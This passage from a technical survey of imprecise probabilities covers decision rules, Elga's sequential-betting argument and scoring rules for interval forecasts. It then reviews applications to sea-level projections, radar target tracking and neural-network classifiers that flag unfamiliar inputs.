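| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

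Every test rules out gamble 4 because its highest expected gain is below the certain 2.35 from gamble 5. Interval dominance does not rule out gamble 6, since its range of expected gains overlaps all the others, but gamble 1 has a higher expected gain at every probability from 0.28 to 0.7. Comparing the ranges does not show this because the top of one range and the bottom of another can belong to different distributions.

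Gamble 5 is not the best choice under any of the distributions, but no single gamble beats it under all of them. It is therefore maximal but not E-admissible. Troffaes prefers E-admissibility in this case, because someone could choose gamble 2 with probability 0.2 and gamble 3 with probability 0.8, which has an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If we allow such random mixtures as acts, or if there are only two acts, E-admissibility and maximality agree.

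Troffaes proves that these relations hold in general:

- Every E-admissible act is maximal. If an act is best under some distribution, no other act can be better under all of them.
- Every maximal act survives interval dominance. An act whose whole range is worse than another's is worse under every distribution.
- Every gamma-minimax act is maximal. If another act had a lower expected loss under every distribution, its upper expected loss would be lower too.

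A gamma-minimax act need not be E-admissible, as gamble 5 shows. Levi proposed finding the E-admissible acts first and then applying the cautious rule to those, which selects gamble 3.

Interval dominance is the weakest test but needs the least computation. For 100 acts it requires 200 bounds, while maximality can require 9,900 pairwise comparisons, each a linear programme. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) therefore suggests using interval dominance to remove poor acts before testing the rest for maximality.

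### Ranking without expected values

In the 1990s Dubois and Prade proposed criteria for people who can rank possibilities and losses but don't trust the numbers enough to average them. The planner places each loss on a scale of badness d(θ) from 0 to 1, and must be willing to compare degrees of badness with degrees of possibility. The pessimistic criterion selects the act with the lowest value of:

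max over θ of { min( f(θ), d(θ) ) }

This value is high only if some result is both bad and fairly possible. The optimistic criterion replaces d(θ) with 1 − d(θ) and selects the act with the highest value, so it favors acts with a result that is both good and fairly possible.

If the planner measures badness by dividing each loss by 50, the pessimistic values are 0.2 for no wall, 0.2 for the medium wall and 0.3 for the high wall. The first two tie because a high rise has possibility 0.2 and so can't contribute more than 0.2, whether it costs 10 million or 50 million. Under the optimistic criterion, the best choice is to build no wall. With f = 1, the pessimistic criterion selects the high wall, as gamma-minimax does.

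The pessimistic criterion can select an act that maximality rejects. Suppose one scheme costs 5 in every case, and another costs 10 after a high rise and nothing otherwise. The criterion assigns them values of 0.1 and 0.2, so it favours the first. Maximality rejects the first because the second has an upper expected loss of only 2. A planner who ignores usable numbers can therefore accept a much higher expected loss.

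### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule of choice can make imprecise probabilities rational. He considers two bets on a claim H:

- Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false.

Someone offers you bet A and then immediately bet B. You know that both offers are coming, and you learn nothing in between. Taking both gains 5 whatever happens, so refusing both seems irrational.

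A person with a single probability p for H never refuses both bets. Bet A has a positive expected gain if p is below 0.6, and bet B has one if p is above 0.4, so at least one of these conditions always holds. But suppose H is the claim that the rise will be middle or high, which the planner gives a probability between 0 and 0.7. The expected gain is then between −2.5 and 15 for A, and between −10 and 7.5 for B. Maximality and E-admissibility allow the planner to refuse each bet when it is considered separately, but a planner who refuses both has turned down a certain gain of 5.

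This differs from an ordinary Dutch book because the planner misses a gain instead of suffering a loss. The planner's prices are also coherent. Under Walley's theory, the planner would pay up to 5 for the two bets together, and misses the gain only because they are offered one at a time.

One reply is that the planner should choose among the four whole plans. Every rule excludes "refuse both", because "take both" gains more in every case. But suppose the planner adopts "refuse A, take B" and has just refused A. Bet B now has the same possible payoffs as it would for someone who had never heard of bet A, and that person may refuse it. A defender of this reply has to explain why the planner may not. The natural answer is that people should carry out the plans they adopt, but then whether an act is rational depends on the past as well as on the act's possible outcomes.

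Gamma-maximin with foresight also avoids the problem. A planner who has taken A will take B, since that guarantees 5, while the lowest expected gain from stopping is −2.5. A planner who has refused A will refuse B too. A planner who foresees this takes A and then B. The drawback is that the value of a bet now depends on which other bets the planner holds, even though the sums are small enough that each extra unit of money is worth the same.

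Another option is to bet as if the probability of each event were the midpoint of its interval. But the planner's midpoints for the three bands sum to 1.1, so someone could sell the planner a bet on each band that pays 1 if the quantity falls in it, and gain 0.1 for certain. The philosopher Sarah Moss pointed out in 2012 that midpoint betting need not match the behaviour of anyone with precise probabilities.

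Philosophers have also attacked Elga's premises. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, likewise holds that Elga hasn't established his claim about sequential choice.

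The replies seem strong enough to block Elga's conclusion. The bets show that a person with imprecise probabilities can't safely judge each offer in isolation, but the planner can't use them to find the one probability the evidence is supposed to support. The dispute continues, partly because of what maximality permits under deep uncertainty. A 2026 forum post, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, relies on Elga to dismiss an argument that we have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any act to any other.

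### Inconsistency over time

Gamma-minimax faces a harder problem when information arrives between decisions. Suppose the planner can wait to see whether there is a sudden loss of ice, which has a probability of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4 after the three bands as before. There are nine plans, since the planner can choose any of the three acts after a loss of ice and any of the three otherwise. These are the best two:

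| Plan | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise | Upper expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium wall in either case | 6 | 6 | 30 | 10.8 |
| High wall after a loss of ice, medium wall otherwise | 6.9 | 8.7 | 24 | 11.22 |

At the start, the gamma-minimax plan is to build the medium wall in either case. But if the ice is then lost, the generalised Bayes rule raises the upper expected loss of the medium wall to 18, while the loss for the high wall is still 15, so the planner now prefers the high wall, contrary to the plan. The possibilistic Bayes' rule also produces this reversal, but only narrowly, with 15.1 for the medium wall against 15 for the high wall.

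The reversal happens because the worst case changes. At the start, the worst distribution for the second plan gives the bands probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Under that distribution, a middle rise is most likely if ice is lost, and a high wall is a waste for a middle rise. After the news, the worst distribution for the medium wall gives the bands probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0.2, which makes a high rise as probable as a low one once the ice has gone.

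A planner who foresees the reversal will compare 10.8 million for building the medium wall now with 11.22 million for waiting, and would pay up to 0.42 million to avoid free information. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value under a single distribution never has a reason to pay to avoid free information. Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld has argued against gamma-maximin in sequential problems generally.

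The planner could instead commit to the original plan, but would then be building a medium wall when their own rule favours a high one. Maximality leaves both plans open at the start and all three walls open after the loss of ice, so it allows a reversal without forcing one. A planner who uses it therefore still needs a reason to stay with a plan.

Some information is valuable even under gamma-minimax. If the planner could learn the rise itself before building, the losses would be 0, 6 and 15, and the upper expected loss would fall from 10.8 to 6, so the planner would pay up to 4.8 million for the information. Under maximality, the answer is less definite. Whichever distribution is right, knowing the rise saves at least 1.8 million on average compared with building the medium wall. At any price below that, maximality therefore rules out building the medium wall without buying the information.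 But it never rules out building no wall and buying no information, because the information is worthless if the rise is certain to be low.

### Paying for an honest interval

So far we have taken the planner's credal set as given. If it comes from an expert, the expert needs a reason to report it honestly. For a single probability, a strictly proper scoring rule provides that reason, because it sets a penalty that the forecaster expects to be lowest only if they state their actual probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared error we used for Lindley's argument. His penalties applied to one number per event, which leaves open whether a penalty on intervals would treat imprecise forecasters more fairly.

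In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that no penalty for interval forecasts can be a single number, vary continuously and be strictly proper. For example, suppose we score an interval by its more favourable end, so that [p, q] gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Everyone would then state [0, 1] and get a penalty of 0. If we add the width q − p to discourage this, [0.25, 0.75] gets 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whether or not the event happens, while a plain 0.5 gets 1/4. A forecaster whose real opinion is [0.25, 0.75] would therefore always get a lower penalty by stating 0.5.

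Adjusting the penalty for width doesn't help. Each forecast has two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, so we can plot it as a point. The points for precise forecasts from 0 to 1 form an unbroken curve, along which one penalty falls as the other rises. If an interval forecast's point lies on or above this curve, some precise forecast does at least as well in both cases, and the forecaster has no reason to state the interval. If it lies below the curve, the interval does better than some precise forecast in both cases, and a person who holds that precise probability will state the interval instead.

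James Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views.

Seidenfeld and his co-authors got around their own result by using two penalties. The first is the Brier score plus 1 if the event doesn't happen. If a forecaster states x, the expected penalty under a probability P is 1 + x² − 2xP. This is highest when P is at the lower end p of their interval, so a gamma-minimax forecaster minimises 1 + x² − 2xp and states x = p. The second penalty is the Brier score plus 1 if the event does happen, and it leads the forecaster to state the upper end in the same way. The two penalties must stay separate, with the second used only to break ties in the first. If they are added together, a completely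 ignorant forecaster gets a total penalty of 2 for stating [0, 1] but only 1.5 for stating 0.5, so honesty again does worse. This makes the method hard to use for paying forecasters, because a payment would combine the two penalties into one number.

### Forecasts for a particular decision

Researchers since 2024 have not refuted the theorem but have studied a different question. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue that we can't evaluate an imprecise forecast without knowing what it will be used for. In their approach, a user takes the gamma-minimax act for the forecast, and the forecast's score is the resulting loss. They then judge each forecast by its worst average score over a set of distributions that describes the data.

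This makes the score meaningful, but it no longer always rewards imprecision. For the sea wall, the single distribution 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the planner's whole credal set both lead to the medium wall, so they get the same score. A forecaster who doesn't know which decision the user faces may need an imprecise forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson also find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas for precise forecasts the aims of scoring well and being calibrated agree.

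Calibration alone is too weak a test. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Ten forecasts of [0.2, 0.5] pass if between two and five of the events happen, but ten forecasts of [0, 1] always pass, even though they are uninformative.

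Another approach uses an ordinary score for precise forecasts to determine which of them an imprecise forecaster would be willing to make. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that this depends on the rule of choice. Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the forecaster's set, even if the set has gaps. Maximality also accepts forecasts in the gaps, which is a drawback if the set contains two experts' opinions and excludes their average. Gamma-minimax selects a single number. With the Brier score, it is the number in the interval closest to 0.5, so the planner would state 0.5 for "middle or high" and 0.2 for "high". With another strictly proper score, the target is 0.577 instead of 0.5. The score still penalizes only one stated forecast, so it gives the forecaster no direct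 reason to list any other acceptable forecasts.

Schervish and colleagues also show that gamma-minimax forecasts can be inconsistent over time. Suppose a completely ignorant forecaster states probabilities that a rise will be "low" and that it will be "low or middle", and is scored by the sum of the two Brier scores. The gamma-minimax forecast is 0.5 for both, which guarantees a total score of 0.5. This implies probabilities of 1/2 for a low rise, 0 for a middle rise and 1/2 for a high rise. If the forecaster then learns that the rise won't be low, conditioning on that makes a high rise certain, but applying gamma-minimax to the new problem gives middle and high 1/2 each.

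Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, first confirm the impossibility in a strong form. If honesty must never do worse under any distribution in the forecaster's set, the score has to be the same for every forecast. They then let the decision maker announce a rule for turning a set into a decision. If the announced rule were to use the midpoint, a forecaster with the interval [0.2, 0.6] could equally well state 0.4. The decision maker therefore announces only that they will choose the weights at random after receiving the forecast.

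For a single event with the Brier score, the method works as follows. The forecaster states [r, s], the decision maker draws a number λ between 0 and 1, and the score applies to λr + (1 − λ)s. If the forecaster's real interval is [p, q] and they evaluate the score with the same weights, misreporting adds an expected penalty of:

[ λ(r − p) + (1 − λ)(s − q) ]²

This is zero for every λ only if r = p and s = q, so only honesty is optimal. Singh and colleagues prove the general result for any decision maker who has a unique best act under each distribution.

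The forecaster's reason to be honest depends largely on the condition about using the same weights. A forecaster who instead judges reports by their upper expected penalty has no such reason. If they are completely ignorant and λ is uniform, the honest report [0, 1] has an expected penalty of 1/3 whether or not the event happens, while stating 0.5 has a penalty of only 1/4.

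## Results in sea-level projection, target tracking and machine learning

Nobody can yet check a forecast of sea level in 2100, so work on sea-level rise can only identify which outcomes are consistent with the present evidence. Researchers can compare error rates in simulated tracking and image classification because the right answers are known.

### The upper end of sea-level rise

In *Bounding probabilistic sea-level projections within the framework of the possibility theory*, Le Cozannet, Manceau and Rohmer (2017) built a possibility function for global sea-level rise by 2100 under high greenhouse-gas emissions. They started from the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which called a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres "likely", the IPCC's term for a probability of at least 66%. Values inside that range therefore get possibility 1, and values outside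 it get about 1/3.

The IPCC gave no physical upper limit for sea-level rise, and other studies suggested limits of 1.5, 2 or 5 metres. Le Cozannet and his co-authors made one possibility function for each limit and averaged the three with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A rise of more than 2 metres is possible only under the 5-metre limit, so its possibility is 0.1 × 1/3, or 3.3%. The table compares their bounds with the range covered by three earlier probabilistic studies that agree with the same IPCC report.

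| Rise of more than | Earlier studies | Possibility function | Weights of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 85% to 97% | 67% to 100% | 67% to 100% |
| 1 m | 3.1% to 18% | 0 to 33% | 0 to 33% |
| 1.5 m | 0 to 1.3% | 0 to 17% | 0 to 6.6% |
| 2 m | 0 to 0.26% | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 0.33% |
| 3 m | 0 to 0.033% | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 0.33% |

A planner who ignores risks below 1% would dismiss a 2-metre rise under the earlier figures, but not under the new ones. Le Cozannet and colleagues conclude that coastal studies have probably underestimated the possibility of severe damage, and they suspect that scientists have censored themselves. The bounds support only the weaker conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.26%. They don't show that the true figure is higher, because they are wide only as a result of including every distribution that fits the constraints, among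 them some that give no chance to a rise above 0.98 metres.

The 3.3% also depends heavily on a judgement about how much weight to give the 5-metre limit. Lowering that weight from 10% to 1% reduces the bound for a 2-metre rise to 0.33%, close to the earlier 0.26%. The weights work like a probability distribution over the three limits, although the right limit is a fixed fact on which experts disagree. Possibility theory was supposed to avoid this kind of precision. Without weights, a planner who took all three limits seriously would give every height from 0.98 to 5 metres a possibility of 1/3.

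The study presents its results as a probability box, which is easier to read but loses information. The possibility function limits the total probability outside the likely range to 1/3. The box limits the probabilities above and below the range to 1/3 each, so the range itself could have a probability of only 1/3, half of what the IPCC said. The study also contained a slip at the lower end. According to the *Corrigendum to the minimum bounds for future sea-level rise*, the minimum of 15 centimetres assumes that the sea returns to its slower twentieth-century rate of rise, not the present 3.4 millimetres a year. The conclusions about high rises don't depend on this.

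The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) used probability boxes. It combined several projections that treat the ice sheets differently, and its likely range ran from the lowest 17th percentile among them to the highest 83rd percentile. For very high emissions, this range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. A second box, in which the IPCC had low confidence, added expert judgement and poorly understood ways for ice sheets to collapse, which raised the upper figure to 1.60 metres. Under the most pessimistic projection in that box, the chance of a rise above 1.6 metres is therefore about 17%. The 2017 possibility function, which was built by weighting limits rather than modelling ice, gives the same bound at that height. The match is only approximate because the two reports use slightly different emissions scenarios and baseline years.

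For planners, the main difference is in presentation. The IPCC kept the well-understood processes separate from the doubtful ones and warned that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. The possibility function merges both into one curve, which is convenient for calculation but hides which part rests on weak evidence. A follow-up study, *Addressing ambiguity in probabilistic assessments of future coastal flooding using possibility distributions*, combines such a curve with ordinary probabilities, as in the planner's flood calculation, to examine how uncertainty about sea level accumulates with other uncertainties, such as future emissions.

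### Tracking objects among false alarms

A radar scan produces a list of points. Some are reflections from aircraft and others are false alarms, and the radar may have missed an aircraft. The scan doesn't show where each point came from, so a tracker has to consider many ways of assigning points to objects. Houssineau first turned to outer measures because of this problem. He treats the correct assignment as a fixed unknown and starts by giving every candidate a possibility of 1.

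Suppose a radar produces two returns, exactly one of which comes from an aircraft. Return A is one standard deviation from the aircraft's predicted position and return B is three. If false alarms are equally common everywhere, the likelihoods of assigning the aircraft to A and to B are in the ratio exp(−1/2) to exp(−9/2), or 0.61 to 0.011. Rescaling so that the larger value is 1 gives A a possibility of 1 and B a possibility of 0.018. A Bayesian tracker computes the same ratio but averages over the two assignments, while the possibilistic tracker uses whichever assignment gives each position the higher possibility.

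With many aircraft, the unknown is a set of tracks. *Uncertainty modelling and computational aspects of data association* (2020) defines a possibility function over such sets. It also assigns each return a possibility of being a false alarm, and this possibility must be below 1. Otherwise, the best-supported explanation would generally be that every return is a false alarm, and the tracker would never detect any aircraft.

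A network of sensors can also count the same information twice. *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking* (Houssineau, Cai and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by splitting a possibility function f into powers, as we did earlier with two copies of one report. Each of n sensors starts with f^(1/n), updates it with its own data, and exchanges the result with its neighbours.

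The description of the object's movement has to be split too. Suppose two sensors share a normal possibility function with variance 1, and the object's movement adds a variance of 1. A central computer would get a variance of 2. Each sensor starts with the square root of the shared function, which has variance 2. If each then adds the full movement, both have variance 3 and their product has variance 1.5, which is too small. If each also uses the square root of the movement's function, both have variance 4 and their product has the correct variance of 2. The paper proves that repeated exchanges recover the central computer's answer if and only if the powers for the prior and the movement match and sum to 1 across the sensors, and the exchanges eventually spread each sensor's information evenly through the network.

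Houssineau and his co-authors tested the possibilistic method on a simulated object that appeared at the fifth of 25 time steps and disappeared at the twentieth. Four sensors each detected it with probability 0.8 and received an average of 25 false alarms per step. The competing methods combined the sensors' probability distributions by arithmetic or geometric averaging. The score combines errors about whether the object is present with errors about its position, and lower is better. Over 1,000 runs with two exchanges per step, the score was 3.1 for the possibilistic method, 12.1 for arithmetic averaging and 13.8 for geometric averaging. Most of the improvement came from correctly recognising whether the object was present, since the position errors were similar.

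The competing filters had the advantage of using the true probabilities that generated the data. The possibilistic filter had only upper bounds, such as a possibility of 0.2 for a missed detection and 1 for a successful one. But each method also had its own settings for discarding unlikely explanations and for deciding when an object was present. Changing the decision threshold for arithmetic averaging from 0.85 to 0.95 made almost no difference to its score, and the paper reports no such check for geometric averaging.

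A more important limitation is the choice of competitors. Averaging rules of this kind are meant to be cautious when nobody knows how the sensors' errors are related, but the errors in this test were independent, so a probabilistic method that exploited the independence would have been a stronger competitor. The possibilistic network came very close to the study's benchmark, a central probabilistic filter with access to all the data. The results therefore show that possibility functions are convenient for sharing information between sensors, but not that a possibilistic tracker beats a probabilistic one when both have all the data.

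The possibilistic method again stayed close to the benchmark in a harder test, where each sensor measured only one coordinate of the object's position or velocity. In another test, six sensors shared up to a quarter of the variance in their errors. At a quarter, they provide only as much information as about 2.7 independent sensors. The shared error hardly affected how soon the method recognised the object, but the method used the known size of the shared part and the competing methods didn't.

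The amount of computation was moderate. In the first test, geometric averaging took 1.10 times as much computation as the possibilistic method, and arithmetic averaging took 0.58 times as much.

### Classifiers that recognise unfamiliar images

A neural network trained to sort pictures into ten classes will put any picture into one of them, often with high confidence. Ideally it would also indicate when a picture is unlike anything in its training data. Many different settings of the network's weights fit the training data well, but they may give different predictions for an unfamiliar picture. A common way to measure this variation is to train an ensemble of perhaps ten networks, which takes ten times as much computation.

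Yao Ni, Houssineau and two co-authors get a measure of it from a single network in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, which builds on the theory of Hieu and colleagues. Their method has four steps:

1. Start from f = 1 and apply the possibilistic Bayes' rule to the weights. Settings that fit the training data well get a high possibility.
2. For a given picture, a prediction p is a list of class probabilities. Give it the possibility of the most possible setting that produces it.
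3. Avoid searching through millions of weights by assuming that a large network can change its prediction for one training picture without affecting the others. The possibility of p is then simply the probability that p gives to the correct label.
4. Train a network to output a positive number αₖ for each class k. These numbers define a possibility function over predictions, proportional to p₁^α₁ × … × p_K^α_K, where K is the number of classes.

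With two classes and outputs of 7 and 3, the last formula gives our coin's possibility function. The sum of the outputs acts like the number of tosses, so a small sum means the network has little evidence for classifying the picture.

To check the assumption in step 3, the authors forced a trained network to fit random labels for one picture at a time. The total loss on the other pictures was about 320 and changed by only about 0.25. But if the network can change its prediction for any one picture without raising the loss on the others, then every prediction for a new, unlabelled picture is fully possible, and f = 1 again. The derivation therefore can't explain why the trained network is more certain about some new pictures than others. That difference must come from how the network generalises.

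The training rule also penalises the network only where its possibility function is higher than the one in step 3, so the network could become arbitrarily overconfident. An extra penalty on the outputs for wrong classes prevents this, and much of the performance depends on it. On a task with 200 bird species, the average score for detecting unfamiliar pictures is 72.2 with the penalty and 53.7 without it.

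The next table gives results for two standard collections of small images, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The unfamiliar images are photographs of house numbers. A detection score of 100 would mean perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar images. RS-NN puts weights on sets of classes, and F-EDL learns a probability distribution over class probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy, 10 classes | Detection, 10 classes | Accuracy, 100 classes | Detection, 100 classes |
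|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility function | 92.0 | 91.7 | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| RS-NN | 91.9 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Ensemble of 10 ordinary networks | 93.8 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Ensemble of 10 possibilistic networks | 93.6 | 94.7 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

The single networks differ little in detection. The possibilistic scores vary between training runs by 1.2 points with 10 classes and 3.3 points with 100. Both figures are larger than the gap to F-EDL, which scores lower with 10 classes and higher with 100. The ordinary ensemble is more accurate on both collections, though it needs ten networks. The possibilistic network takes about as much computation to train as an ordinary one.

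The advantage is larger on the bird pictures, where the single possibilistic network has an accuracy of 56.0%, against 51.8% for the best other single network and 52.6% for the ensemble. For the smaller images, the authors took the scores of F-EDL and its relatives from the F-EDL paper, but for the birds they ran the other methods themselves. They report tuning each one, but the larger gap could partly reflect the quality of that tuning as well as the harder task. Houssineau is an author of both this study and the tracking study, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

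The method also works on a language model. Ni and his co-authors trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on one set of school science questions and tested whether it could recognise questions from three other sets. Its detection scores were 90.4, 95.1 and 90.2, compared with 88.6, 94.3 and 83.9 for the best competitor. An ordinary ensemble scored between 54 and 64. The best competitor's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points against 3.1.

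### From integrals to optimisation

Bayesian learning is expensive for neural networks because Bayes' rule requires an integral over all settings of the weights. Variational inference avoids it by searching a simple family, such as the normal distributions, for the member closest to the posterior. But comparing each candidate with the posterior still involves averages, which are integrals too. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* replaces them with optimisation. For a loss ℓ and a prior possibility function f that is positive everywhere, define:

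D(g, θ) = −ℓ(θ) − log g(θ) + log f(θ)

The paper proves that:

log sup over θ of { exp(−ℓ(θ)) f(θ) } = sup over g of { inf over θ of D(g, θ) } = inf over g of { sup over θ of D(g, θ) }

Here g ranges over all possibility functions. Any g that is nowhere above the posterior solves the first search, and any g that is nowhere below it solves the second, so only the posterior solves both. If g is restricted to a simple family, the first search tends to give possibilities that are too low, and the second tends to give ones that are too high. The second is therefore the cautious choice, but the image classifier above was trained with a comparison of the first kind.

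The coin example shows the difference. A normal possibility function centred at 0.7 is at or above the coin's posterior everywhere if its variance is at least about 0.025, slightly more than the 0.021 we got from the curvature at the peak. But no normal function is at or below the posterior everywhere, because a normal function is always positive and the posterior is zero at a bias of 1.

The paper derives a family of training algorithms from these searches. They adjust the weights by dividing the slope of the loss by an estimate of its curvature, much as the popular algorithm Adam does. On the collection with 100 classes, the three versions are between 65.5% and 67.4% accurate, compared with 64.9% for the best competitors. With 10 classes they reach about 91%. Monte Carlo dropout reaches 92.3%, but it averages 64 randomised passes through the network for each prediction, whereas the possibilistic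 algorithms use one. The averaging seems to help calibration, because with 100 classes the possibilistic algorithms' confidence is off by about 10 percentage points, against 7 for the two best competitors.

These experiments test the training algorithm more than the representation of uncertainty. The basic version fixes the width of the possibility function in advance and returns only its centre, so the result is a single ordinary network. The experiments also use only normal functions with the same width in every direction.

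Active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label next, makes more direct use of the distinction between chance and ignorance. The most useful examples are those whose labels are uncertain because of ignorance rather than chance, since the program learns something new from them. Thomas and Houssineau propose two rules for finding such examples. To apply the rules to classification, they develop a possibilistic version of the Gaussian process, a flexible model that gives an uncertainty for every possible input.

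### Credal sets on similar tasks

A credal set can also represent a network's ignorance. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes how to build one from a lower and an upper probability for each class. Credal deep ensembles do this by training several networks that output probability intervals. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), they detect unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary ensembles do and are about as accurate on familiar ones.

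*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports the best detection scores among the methods it compares, both for inputs that resemble the training data and for very different ones. Its credal sets widen when the network's internal description of an input differs from those of the training data, so that predictions are cautious when the data change. The planner uses credal sets in a similar way to choose a wall.

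RS-NN allows a rough comparison between the two theories on one task, since its weights on sets of classes form a belief function, which determines a credal set. Its results were close to the possibilistic network's on the 10-class images, but it was clearly less accurate on the birds, at 46.2% against 56.0%. For the birds, however, Ni and his co-authors measured RS-NN's ignorance by an entropy rather than by the gap between lower and upper probabilities, so the comparison doesn't test the main advantage of a credal set.

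The two approaches can also be combined. In 2025 Timo Löhr and colleagues built credal sets from all models whose relative likelihood exceeds a threshold. Houssineau makes his outer measure coherent in essentially the same way.

Detection scores have a more basic weakness as a measure of ignorance. The 2026 credal study cites an objection that uncertainty about a picture's label differs from uncertainty about where the picture came from. For example, a classifier trained only on photographs can still be right to be sure that a cartoon shows a dog. The scores also depend only on how a method ranks the pictures, so dividing every measure of ignorance by ten wouldn't change them. They therefore can't show whether possibilities are calibrated or credal sets are wide enough. The credal study adds a more direct check by measuring how often its sets contain the true class probabilities and how small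 the sets are.
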